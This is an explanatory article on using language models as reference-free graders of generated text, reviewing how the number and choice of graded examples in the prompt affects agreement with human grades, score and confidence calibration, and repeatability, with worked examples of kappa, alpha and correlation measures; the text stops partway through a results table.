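# Grading generated text with a language model and no reference answer: how the number of examples in the prompt affects agreement and calibration

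## How a language model grades text without a reference answer, and how its grades are checked

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have used these models to grade writing as well as produce it. A developer gives the model a text, usually written by another model, and instructions for grading it, and the model outputs a grade. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the grading model is called the judge. It has spread among people who need grades for thousands of answers, summaries or translations and cannot pay anyone to read them all.

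Older automatic methods need a person to write a reference, meaning a correct or model answer, for every item. BLEU and ROUGE, the two best known, count the words and phrases that a translation or summary shares with its reference, so a good text that uses different words scores badly. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that counting shared words works poorly for stories and instructional texts. A language model judge can do reference-free grading, which means it sees no correct or model answer to the item, although it may still see a source document, such as the article that a summary condenses.

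The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) traces grading text with a language model to three 2023 papers, by Zheng and colleagues, Chiang and Lee, and Kocmi and Federmann. It also lists early complaints that slight changes to the instructions can alter the grades, that longer texts tend to get higher grades, and that results are hard to reproduce because vendors keep updating the commercial models used as judges.

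People who set up a judge often add a few already graded texts to the prompt, hoping the judge will grade as those graders did. Whether this works, and how many examples it takes, has to be tested. The answer depends partly on how one measures the difference between a judge's grades and a person's, since common measures can rank two judges differently.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

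The judge receives a task x (what the writer had to do, with any source document), a text y that attempts it, a criterion c, and k demonstrations. A demonstration is an already graded text that stands in the prompt as an example, with or without a written reason for its grade. In symbols, the grade is

s = J(x, y, c, D), where D = {(x₁, y₁, s₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ, sₖ)}

and each sᵢ in D is a grade that somebody assigned beforehand. The number k is the shot count. With k = 0 the judge works zero-shot, with a handful of demonstrations few-shot, and with dozens or more many-shot. Gu and colleagues use a more general notation, in which the model's output depends on the item combined with a "context", and the demonstrations form part of that context. The model itself does not change. Demonstrations act only by changing the text that the model has to continue, which researchers call in-context learning,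 and they have no effect on the next item unless the user sends them again.

A short prompt for grading summaries, with k = 2, might look like this:

```
Rate how well the article supports the summary,
from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

Article: The library will close on Mondays from May.
Weekend hours stay the same.
Summary: From May the library is shut on Mondays.
Score: 5

Article: The bridge reopened on Tuesday after six weeks
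of repairs. Lorries are still barred.
Summary: The bridge reopened to all traffic after six weeks.
Score: 2

Article: The council approved a budget of £40 million.
Two members voted against.
Summary: The council unanimously approved a £40 million budget.
Score:
```

The model writes the text it assigns the highest probability after the last "Score:". The two demonstrations show what the instruction leaves out: the reply should be a bare digit, this grader takes off three points for one wrong detail (another might take off one), and an omission, such as the weekend hours missing from the library summary, loses no points. They contain no information about the council.

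This is why a graded example is not a reference for the item being graded. A reference for the third item would be an approved summary of the council article, such as "The council passed a £40 million budget with two votes against", which the judge could compare with the new summary. The graded summary of the bridge article only shows the judge how to mark.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compares judge designs, using prompts both with and without a reference answer. One of its prompts for rating how toxic a sentence is contains three example sentences, scored at the bottom, middle and top of a seven-point scale, but no correct score for the new sentence. This is reference-free grading with k = 3. For marking answers to hard exam questions, the judge always received the verified correct answer, and the longer prompts also included a set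 of worked examples. One worked example asks for the multiplicative inverse of 7 modulo 29, which is 25, since 7 × 25 = 175 is one more than a multiple of 29. It demonstrates careful checking but provides no facts about, say, a medieval law question. The verified answer provides those facts, so results from this second task are evidence about judges with an answer key.

The model's reply is usually a score, a verdict or a preference. A score may run from 1 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, or along a finer scale such as 0 to 100. A verdict is a yes or no, or a pass or fail. A preference names the better of two texts, sometimes with a third option for ties, and in some designs with separate options for "both good" and "both bad". Gu and colleagues also list multiple-choice formats, such as picking from a list the facts that a summary contains, and note that these are rarer. They cite evidence that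 models agree with people more closely on preferences than on scores. However, a plain preference doesn't show whether the better text was any good. Demonstrations take the same form as the reply, so a demonstration for preferences contains two texts and the name of the better one.

The range of the grading scale also affects agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The average human score and the average model score agreed best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10, although the students agreed well among themselves on every scale and so did the models. When the same model graded the same items on different scales, its scores agreed well on fairly objective material and much less well on open-ended answers and summaries. So two studies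 that found different effects of demonstrations may differ partly because one graded out of 5 and the other out of 10.

### What the judge has to know for each criterion

The council summary can serve once more to separate three criteria that people easily run together.

A text is factually consistent if its source supports every claim in it. For example, the word "unanimously" is inconsistent with an article that reports two votes against. The judge only has to compare two passages, both of which are in the prompt. Gu and colleagues reproduce a yes/no prompt for this check: "Is the sentence supported by the article?"

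A text is accurate if what it says is true. Suppose that the newspaper got the sum wrong and the council approved £45 million. A summary that gives £40 million is then consistent with its source but inaccurate. To mark it down, the judge needs the right figure, which can only come from its training data if it has no reference or search tool. Graded summaries about libraries and bridges won't supply that figure, however many the prompt includes. They might make the judge more likely to mark down sums of money in general, but that wouldn't always improve its grades.

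A text is informative if it conveys the content its reader needs. "The council held a vote on its budget" is consistent and accurate, but it doesn't tell a resident how much the council will spend. To grade informativeness, the judge needs information about who is reading and why, which neither the source nor general knowledge provides. The prompt can supply it through the instruction or through demonstrations. For example, if human graders gave low marks to every summary that omitted the main figure, a few of those summaries with their marks would show that preference.

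By this reasoning, demonstrations should help most where the standard depends on the graders' purposes or habits, and least where the model lacks a fact. For factual consistency, they can show how to use the scale, such as whether a text should lose one point or three for a wrong word, but the model must still compare the text with its source. This is only an expectation, and a demonstration may also help by reminding the model to look for a kind of error it could already detect.

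Published studies do not separate these names as neatly. In SummEval, a widely used collection of 1,600 graded summaries, experts score fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance. "Consistency" here means factual consistency, and "relevance" is closest to informativeness. In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) counted the evaluation methods in papers on text generation. They found so many spellings and near-synonyms that they had to merge them, and "factual consistency" was merged into "factuality". In their lists, informativeness is among the ten criteria that researchers most often give to human graders, but not among the ten they most often give to judges.

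People also agree more on some criteria than on others. Careful readers should mostly agree on whether one sentence follows from another, but they can reasonably differ on how readable a text is (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Correlation*). What counts as a good result for a judge therefore depends on the criterion.

### Measuring agreement with human grades

Suppose that people have given six texts the grades 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 on a five-point scale. Judge A gives the same texts 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, which keeps them in the right order but is one point too high every time. Judge B gives them 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, using each grade as often as the people do but swapping the grades of the third and fourth texts.

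| Measure | What it captures | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | share of texts with identical grades | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Within-one agreement | share of texts at most one point apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mean signed error | average of judge minus human | +1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | average size of the gap | 1 | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa | exact agreement beyond chance | −0.29 | 0.54 |
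| Quadratic weighted kappa | the same, with large misses costing more | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | agreement beyond chance, for any number of graders | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Spearman correlation | agreement on the order | 1 | 0.76 |

Suppose judge A is a model with no demonstrations, and adding three demonstrations turns its grades into those of judge B. The demonstrations did harm as measured by Spearman correlation, which falls from 1 to 0.76, but brought a large improvement as measured by kappa. Both results are correct for the measure used. Judge A is the better choice for finding out which text is best, but a worrying one for anyone who has promised to publish every text that scores 3 or more. None of these figures shows that subtracting one point from each of judge A's grades would make them perfect, while no such adjustment would correct judge B's.

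*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models, reports exact and within-one agreement for grades from 1 to 5, along with the mean signed difference between judges' and people's grades. Within-one agreement is easy to reach on a short scale, and here it does not distinguish the two judges. The mean signed difference shows which judge grades too high, but high and low errors cancel, so judge B's zero does not mean that it made no mistakes. For this reason, Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who call this measure bias, also report the mean absolute error.

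Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical grades, and pₑ is the share expected if the judge kept the same mix of grades but assigned them to the texts at random. Judge B matches the people on four of six texts, so pₒ = 0.67. Randomly assigning its grades would produce matches on 28% of texts, so κ = (0.67 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.54. Judge A never matches the people, though randomly assigning its grades would produce matches on 22% of texts, so its kappa is negative.

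Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure a lot. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of answers to open-ended questions, and found that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance cannot explain all of that drop, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if people and judge each chose either side half the time. The paper's agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and if the kappa includes those pairs, ties probably explain much of the rest. Even so, a raw percentage means little unless the reader knows the mix of labels behind it.

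Kappa can also mislead in the other direction, because a low kappa with high raw agreement may reflect a rare label rather than an erratic judge. If people fail five of 100 texts and the judge also fails five, but only two of those are the same, they agree on 94 texts. Kappa is still only 0.37, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures because one answer often dominates in safety testing.

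Plain kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in essay scoring, charges each miss by the square of its size:

κw = 1 − (mean squared gap on the same text) / (mean squared gap over all pairings of a judge's grade with a human grade)

For judge A the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom 2.83, which gives 0.65. For judge B they are 0.33 and 1.83, which gives 0.82. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that shows where the loss comes from:

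κw ≈ r × 2σJσH / (σJ² + σH² + (μJ − μH)²)

In this formula, r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones, μJ and μH are their averages, and σJ and σH are their spreads. The second factor equals 1 when the averages and spreads match, and shrinks as they move apart. Judge A has r = 1 and the same spread as the human graders, so its weighted kappa is below 1 only because the averages differ by one point. Demonstrations could therefore raise weighted kappa by improving how well the judge distinguishes better texts from worse ones, or merely by moving its average to the human average, and these two effects can't be told apart from weighted kappa alone.

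Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea, in the form that Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give it:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement within texts) / (disagreement expected from the overall mix of grades)

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of graders, and they don't all have to grade every text. One can count disagreement as all or nothing, by distance in rank, or by squared distance as in the table, and a reported alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. Elangovan and colleagues object to using such coefficients on model judges at all. Alpha was a tool for checking human coders, whose mistakes are largely random and don't recur when someone repeats the work, whereas a model's mistakes tend to be systematic. A correction for chance agreement is not designed to detect systematic mistakes. Alpha also assumes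 that the graders are interchangeable, which a person and a model are not.

Spearman correlation replaces each grade by its rank and correlates the ranks. It ignores how the judge uses the scale, which is useful when the aim is to rank several systems. Ties are a problem for it on short scales. If a grader spreads 100 texts over the grades 1 to 5, at least one grade must cover 20 or more texts, and Elangovan and colleagues note that statisticians dispute how well rank correlations handle ties. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several measures together because a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can have a high correlation with human grades even when its own grades are far from them. Li and colleagues criticize Pearson correlation for the same reason and prefer a measure of absolute agreement. Correlations don't measure score calibration, which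 is whether a given grade from the judge means the same quality as that grade from a person.

Grades are often used to make decisions, and then the direction of the errors matters. Suppose a text passes with a grade of 3 or higher. People pass three of the six texts. Judge A passes those three and two that people fail. Judge B passes one text that people fail and fails one that people pass. Each judge agrees with people on four of the six decisions, and both have a kappa of 0.33 for pass and fail. But all of judge A's errors are false passes, compared with half of judge B's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the share of errors that are false passes leniency. It is calculated only from errors, so a judge that makes one mistake in a thousand decisions can have a leniency of 100%.

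A judge may also give the same item a different grade when it grades it again. Repeatability is how often the grade stays the same. High repeatability is only weak evidence that a judge is good, because a judge that always picked the first text would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found two judges with repeatability above 0.95 that also had a marked preference for one position. They detected the preference by swapping the order of the texts.

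### The limit set by noise in the human grades

All these measures use human grades as the standard, but human graders make mistakes. They get tired, misread texts, or grade more harshly on some days than on others. Even a judge that recognised the true quality of every text would disagree with the mistaken grades, so it could not reach perfect agreement.

Uto works out how far out of reach it is, using the classical theory of mental tests. Each human grade is a true score plus a random error:

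X = T + ε

The reliability ρ of the human grades is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores T. A judge that returned exactly T would correlate with the human grades at only √ρ. If the judge's grades also have the same average and spread as the human grades, its weighted kappa can be at most about √ρ.

Suppose the variance of a human grader's errors is a quarter of the variance of the true scores. The grader's marks then have a reliability of 1 / 1.25 = 0.80, and a perfect judge would correlate with them at √0.80 = 0.89. Averaging the marks of two such graders halves the error variance, which raises the reliability to 0.89 and the perfect judge's correlation to 0.94. A second human grader, with independent errors of the same size, would correlate with the first at only 0.80. So the agreement between two people, which many studies treat as the best a judge could achieve,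 is well below what a perfect judge would reach.

In Uto's essay data, agreement between human scorers is well below the estimated ceiling. On ASAP, a set of school essays with two human scores each, the weighted kappa between the two scorers averages 0.75 and the estimated ceiling is 0.93. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, the figures are 0.50 and 0.82. An essay-scoring program that reaches 0.6 on ELLIPSE therefore exceeds human-human agreement but is still well below the ceiling. Uto also proposes an intermediate benchmark, the agreement that one more human scorer would reach with the average of the original pair, which is 0.81 on ASAP and 0.58 on ELLIPSE. The derivation assumes that the scorers err independently. If they share a bias, such as one against short essays, averaging does not remove it, and a judge without that bias has a lower ceiling than the formula gives.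 A judge that learned the bias from graded examples would agree more with the scorers without grading any better.

The minimum check on a judge is to compare its grades with people's grades on the same items. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, does this with six people and 90 labelled responses. Its judge reached a kappa of 0.71 with the human labels, and the people reached 0.76 with each other. Readers need the second figure to tell whether 0.71 is poor or close to the best a person could do.

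Disagreement among human labelers can also make a model judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues took a large set of sentence pairs in which five people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. Over the whole set, the model's labels agreed with the human majority slightly better (alpha 0.72) than the people agreed with each other (0.70). On the items where all five people agreed, however, the model's alpha with them was 0.83, compared with 1 among the people. The model's apparent parity came from the contested items. Where people were most divided, their own alpha fell to 0.04, while the model's was 0.37. In a simulation, even random labels seemed reasonably good once enough of the human labels conflicted, because when two people disagree, a third label cannot do worse than they did.

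The gap on the unanimous items is somewhat exaggerated. Human agreement there is 1 because the researchers selected items on which everyone agreed, and a sixth person would presumably have disagreed on a few. Still, separating unanimous items from contested ones is sound advice, and it applies directly to experiments with demonstrations. An average gain in agreement might come from the clear cases, where the judge was making real mistakes, or from the contested ones, where it has learned to match a particular panel's judgments.

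Nakamura and colleagues interpret such disagreement more favourably to the models. They had 13 models and three human coders apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement were lower on the same texts, and clearer instructions raised both. They conclude that much of what looks like model error is ambiguity in the text or the rules. The models were classifying political texts, not grading generated writing, so they may not match human coders as closely when grading. The finding about clearer instructions probably still applies, since demonstrations are another way to make a vague rule definite.

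### Confidence

Some judges return a confidence along with the verdict, either as a stated percentage or through the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Confidence calibration asks whether verdicts with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the N verdicts into bins of similar confidence, compares in each bin b the average confidence with the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight by the number n_b of verdicts it holds:

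ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

If a judge gives ten verdicts at 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.2. If it also gives ten verdicts at 60% confidence and six are right, the gap for that group is zero, and the overall calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.1.

Ten verdicts are too few to show that a judge is overconfident. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the long run when it reports 90% confidence would still get seven or fewer of ten such verdicts right about 7% of the time. A low calibration error also doesn't make confidence useful. A judge that reported 70% confidence in every verdict and was right 70% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which verdicts a person should check.

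A judge can have perfect confidence calibration and poor score calibration. Judge A from the six-text example scores every text one point too high, but preferences based on those scores would never favor the worse text, so 100% confidence in them would be justified. Noise in human grades also affects confidence calibration, because "right" usually means "the same as the human label". If people split seven to three on a text, a judge that gives the majority's verdict with 95% confidence will look overconfident compared with one randomly chosen person and underconfident compared with the majority.

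### How often studies check their judge

Many papers that use a judge don't compare its grades with human ones, but such comparisons are more common than one published figure suggests. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that fewer than 8% of studies employing a judge explicitly validate it against human judgement. The number comes from Yang and colleagues, who used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and checked the results by hand for 110 of them. After filtering, they had 3,334 papers on generating text. Of these, 433 used both a judge and human graders, and 254 of the 433 compared the two. The figure of under 8% comes from dividing 254 by all 3,334 papers, including those that used no judge. Only 31 of the machine translation papers used one, for example. The share is 59% among the 433 papers with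 both kinds of grading, and among all papers with a judge it must lie between 8% and 59%.

About four in ten papers that used both a language-model judge and human graders did not report how the two compared. Among those that did, average correlations ranged from 0.35 for fluency to as high as 0.71 for overall quality. For most other criteria, including factuality, Yang and colleagues found only three to eight results to average.

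## Grading summaries with one to four examples

*Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (Jain, Keshava and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that compared its judge with human graders and varied the number of examples in the prompt. The judge was text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that is now several generations old. At the time, a program that graded several qualities of a text separately usually needed training on a large set of graded or artificially damaged texts. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether a few examples could replace that training.

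Their prompt listed up to four summaries, each followed by a label such as "Consistency:" and a human score between 0 and 1, and ended with the new summary, the same label and a blank. It contained no instructions, so the model had to infer what to grade and how strictly from the label and the scores. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model write its most probable answer instead of a random one.

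The summaries came from SummEval, in which 16 summarization systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Jain and colleagues set aside all 64 summaries of four articles as a pool of examples and kept the other 1,536 for testing. To save money, they used only 200 of those to compare different numbers of examples. They stopped at four examples because the prompts for factual consistency included whole articles, and no more would fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The prompts for coherence and fluency contained only summaries and had room for more examples, but the researchers kept the same maximum for every criterion.

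| Criterion | Other text in the prompt | From one example to four | Four random examples | Four stratified examples | Best older metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | source article | no gain | 0.486 | 0.298 | 0.433 |
| Relevance | reference summary | gain | 0.467 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| Coherence | none | gain | 0.476 | 0.497 | 0.591 |
| Fluency | none | no gain | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.445 |

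The last three columns give Spearman correlations with the human scores on all 1,536 summaries. The older metrics are BARTScore, which uses the probability that a smaller language model assigns to the summary, and two trained metrics, UniEval and CTC. The judge compared each summary with a reference summary when grading relevance, so the relevance row is not evidence about grading without references.

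### Which criteria improved

More examples raised the correlation for relevance and coherence but not for factual consistency or fluency. Jain and colleagues call the overall improvement slight and attribute the difference between criteria to how the human scores are distributed. Nearly all SummEval summaries have perfect or almost perfect scores for factual consistency and fluency, so one example with a score of 1.0 already shows most of how the graders used the scale. Scores for relevance and coherence are spread out, so each further example can show a new part of the range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw a similar split in ten models in 2026, when longer prompts with examples raised agreement on toxicity but hardly changed it on sentiment, where it was already very high.

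The split also fits the expectation that examples help most when the standard depends on what the graders wanted. That would favor relevance and coherence even if scores on all four criteria were equally spread. SummEval cannot separate this explanation from the one based on score spread, because the criterion that depends least on the graders' wishes also has some of the most lopsided scores. Separating them would require a set of summaries with many factual errors of varying seriousness.

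With one example, the judge came close to some of the weaker older metrics on relevance and coherence. BARTScore, for instance, reaches 0.357 and 0.445 respectively. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model had learned what these criteria mean during its original training, and that the example mainly helped bring out that knowledge. This is plausible, since one scored summary is unlikely to teach a model what coherence is. But they did not test the judge without examples, so the study can't show how much the first one contributed.

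The gains are also small compared with the noise. A correlation of 0.45 on 200 summaries has a standard error of about 0.06, although grading the same summaries at each shot count removes some of that uncertainty from the comparison. The choice of examples matters about as much. Jain and colleagues tried three random sets of four examples, and the correlation for a single criterion varied by up to about 0.07. They describe this as reasonably stable, which is fair for practical grading, but the variation is large for a study of whether a third or fourth example helps. They do not mention repeating the shot-count test with other examples.

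### Random and stratified examples

Jain and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed how they chose the four examples. In random sampling, they picked one summary at random from each of the four articles. In stratified sampling, they divided the scale into four equal parts (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on) and took one summary from each part, again from different articles. If a part had no suitable summary, they took one from another part.

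Stratified examples lowered the Spearman correlation for factual consistency from 0.486 to 0.298. They raised it slightly for coherence, from 0.476 to 0.497, and the correlations for relevance and fluency changed by similarly small amounts. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily come from the random choice of examples, but a fall of 0.19 is well outside the variation between random sets.

The paper's explanation is that the model continues the pattern of scores in the prompt. Suppose that 90% of the summaries in the example pool have a consistency score close to 1. Four chosen at random will all score close to 1 about two times in three (0.9⁴ = 0.66), and the prompt will then show scores such as 1.0, 1.0, 0.97 and 1.0. The model gives the new summary a high score too, unless the summary contains strong evidence against it. This is usually right, since nine in ten new summaries also deserve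 a high score.

Stratified examples from the same pool might have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, which makes low scores look as common as high ones. The model spreads its scores over the range, so its average moves towards the middle while the human scores stay near the top. Human scores for coherence are already spread out, so random and stratified examples have similar scores and the choice between them matters little.

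This explains why the scores are too low, but the fall in Spearman correlation means that the order of the summaries changed too. Ties are a likely reason. Suppose people give nine summaries 1.0 and one flawed summary 0.3. A judge also gives the flawed summary its lowest score, but spreads the other nine over nine different scores between 0.5 and 1. Its correlation with the human scores is only 0.52, although it found the same flawed summary. So the correlation may have fallen to 0.298 because the judge gave different scores to good summaries that the human graders scored the same, rather than because it missed more errors. Someone who only wants to catch unsupported claims might lose less from stratified examples than the correlation suggests.

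Ties also affect the comparison with older metrics. UniEval and BARTScore give finely graded scores that rarely tie, so they lose correlation on factual consistency even when they rank the flawed summaries lowest. A judge that gives most summaries 1.0 avoids that loss, which may explain part of its lead over UniEval (0.486 against 0.433).

Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) later took stratified choice further in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. They gave three models one example for every grade on the scale and measured how often each model's grade exactly matched a human one. On factual consistency in SummEval, the match rate fell from 84% to 75% for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 69% to 37% for Llama 3 70B, and from 69% to 12% for Mixtral 8x7B. One would expect such drops if evenly spread examples pull grades away from the top of the scale.

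Exact matches with human scores also became rarer for coherence and relevance in all three models, although the human scores for those criteria are spread out. Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that the added examples made the prompts too long or complex for the models to follow well. For fluency, where human scores are again mostly near the top, matches became more common in all three models, with Claude's rate rising from 5% to 36%. Without examples, the models had almost never matched the human fluency grades, so almost any change in how they used the scale could have helped. Including an example for every grade therefore seems to greatly change how a judge uses the scale, but whether that helps depends on where its grades were before.

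Jain and colleagues recommend random sampling by default because it brings the distribution of the judge's scores closer to that of human scores, and where stratified sampling does better, the difference is small. This advice assumes that the texts to be graded resemble the pool from which the examples are drawn. If a developer takes examples from a good summarization system and then grades a bad one, the random examples will mostly have high scores, which don't fit the summaries being graded.

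### Why more examples might improve score calibration

Jain and colleagues also expected more examples to improve score calibration, because a larger random sample is less likely to contain only a narrow range of scores. When they drew four random examples for coherence, all four had scores between 0.7 and 1.0, and the judge's own scores then clustered in that range. If 60% of the pool lies between 0.7 and 1.0, the chance that every example does is 0.6ᵏ for k examples, which is 13% for four, 1.7% for eight and 0.03% for sixteen.

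Small random samples usually miss rare scores. If 5% of the pool scores below 0.3, four random examples include at least one such summary only 19% of the time. With sixteen examples the chance is 56%, and with 64 it is 96%. Without one, the model has no example of what a summary worth 0.2 looks like, which the paper names as a drawback of random sampling. Stratified sampling shows the whole range with only four examples, but it makes bad summaries look far more common than they are. A large random sample can show both what a low-scoring summary looks like and how rare such summaries are.

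Correlations could not test this prediction, and the study did not go beyond four examples. The argument assumes that the model gives all its examples similar weight, however many there are. If it relied mostly on the last few, a longer list would not protect it from an unlucky draw of examples.

Another result in the paper bears on score calibration. Three people graded summaries that GPT-3, BRIO and T0 wrote of 100 CNN articles, and the judge graded the same systems. People gave GPT-3 an average of 4.80 out of 5, BRIO 4.65 and T0 4.27. The judge's averages were in the same order, at 0.937, 0.929 and 0.904, whereas ROUGE and BARTScore both put GPT-3 last. But when the human grades are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, people put GPT-3 ahead of T0 by 0.13 and the judge by only 0.03, so the judge greatly understated the difference. Its correct ranking is also weak evidence, because a random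 order of three systems would be right one time in six, and the judge was itself a GPT-3 model grading GPT-3's summaries.

### Examples without grades

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *GPTScore*, tested up to twelve examples on a judge that works differently. It never writes a grade. The prompt T contains an instruction, such as to rewrite a text so that it is more grammatical, and the text to start from. The score of a candidate h is the weighted sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its successive words or word fragments hₜ:

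score(h) = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, T)

All weights wₜ are equal. A candidate gets a high score if the model would be likely to write it in response to that instruction. The examples are further pairs of texts in the same format, without grades. They can show the model what a good rewriting looks like, but not how strict the human graders were or how they used the scale.

The shot-count test used English translations of Chinese texts. People had graded the translations for accuracy, fluency and overall quality. Five GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, scored them with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 examples. The judge started from a reference translation, so this test was not reference-free either. The first version of *GPTScore* (2023) stated that the judge started from the source text, and the published version corrects this. The table gives Spearman correlations with the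 human scores for the two largest models.

| Model and criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, accuracy | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.317 |
| text-davinci-001, fluency | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| text-davinci-001, overall | 0.326 | 0.334 | 0.353 | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.391 |
| text-davinci-003, accuracy | 0.295 | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.298 |
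| text-davinci-003, fluency | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.216 | 0.191 | 0.215 | 0.218 |
| text-davinci-003, overall | 0.328 | 0.314 | 0.329 | 0.335 | 0.322 | 0.325 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that examples significantly improve the judge and that the gains for accuracy mostly stop after four. This holds for text-davinci-001 and, for accuracy and fluency, the smaller models. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned further with human feedback, gained almost nothing however many examples it was given. In the smallest model, a single example lowered the correlation for accuracy from 0.237 to 0.225 and for fluency from 0.063 to 0.049, which the researchers attribute to a single example being one-sided.

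Jain and colleagues also used text-davinci-003 to grade summaries, and in their study extra examples did help with relevance and coherence. Two differences in the prompts could explain the different results. Fu and colleagues told the model what to do, which left less for the examples to convey, and their examples had no grades. One would expect these results if grades are the useful part of an example for a model that already understands the task. But the two studies also used different texts and criteria, so the comparison is only suggestive.

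The name of a criterion is a poor predictor of whether extra examples will help. For fluency, they did not improve the correlation in the summaries, but they doubled text-davinci-001's correlation in the translations, which had been almost zero.

### Informativeness

SummEval has scores for relevance but not for informativeness itself, and Jain and colleagues graded relevance with a reference. Experiments that explicitly grade informativeness mostly compare prompts with and without examples.

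Fu and colleagues also tested examples in the prompt on short restaurant descriptions that programs had written from data, again with references. Examples raised the GPT-3 models' average correlation with human informativeness scores from 0.38 to 0.44 on one set of descriptions and from 0.25 to 0.32 on another. For the three other model families they tested, this correlation fell on both sets. Across all four families, examples improved the grading of naturalness and fluency, but the grading of informativeness changed little.

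Van den Burg and colleagues included the informativeness of summaries from the Newsroom collection in their test with one example per grade. With the examples, exact agreement with people fell from 33% to 29% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 35% to 28% for Llama 3 70B, and rose from 16% to 19% for Mixtral 8x7B. The human graders matched each other only 32% of the time. Claude and Llama already agreed with people at least that often without examples, so they had little room to improve on this measure.

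In *Report Cards* (2024), a judge given two or three examples graded how informative excerpts from profiles of language models were about those models' abilities. With two examples, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 and a kappa of 0.14 with human volunteers' scores, and differed from them by an average of 1.15 points on a five-point scale. The prompts also included the volunteers' instructions, so comparing them with a prompt that had no examples or instructions would not isolate the effect of the examples. No published experiment appears to have tested a wider range of example counts for grading informativeness.

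## Repeated gradings with one to 128 examples

Jain and colleagues stopped at four examples because their prompts had no room for more. By 2024 some commercial models could read prompts as long as a book. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave a judge 128 examples and more. They mainly measured the judge's repeatability by having it grade the same answers more than once.

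Meta's LLaMA3-70B answered problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The judge, GPT-4o, graded each answer from 1 to 10 and gave a reason. Its prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but did not define any point on the scale or include a reference answer.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o often gave the same answer different grades. Between two gradings of all 1,319 test problems, 588 grades (45%) changed, and only 487 answers (37%) got the same grade three times. Asking for the explanation before the grade made almost no difference.

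Song and colleagues varied the number of examples on the first 200 test problems. They drew the examples at random from GSM8K's separate training problems, with a new draw for each answer. The sets were nested, so a prompt with eight examples contained the four from the smaller prompt and four new ones. The table shows how many of the 200 answers received the same grade both times.

| Examples that vary in number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
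|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded examples | 88 | 82 | 86 | 92 | 109 | 137 | 139 | 143 | 142 |
| Ungraded answers, plus one graded example | 88 | 87 | 101 | 91 | 94 | 89 | 105 | 102 | 88 |
| Ungraded answers, plus two graded examples | 88 | 110 | 105 | 116 | 125 | 112 | 112 | 117 | 127 |
| Ungraded answers, plus four graded examples | 88 | 85 | 101 | 90 | 103 | 105 | 103 | 109 | 114 |

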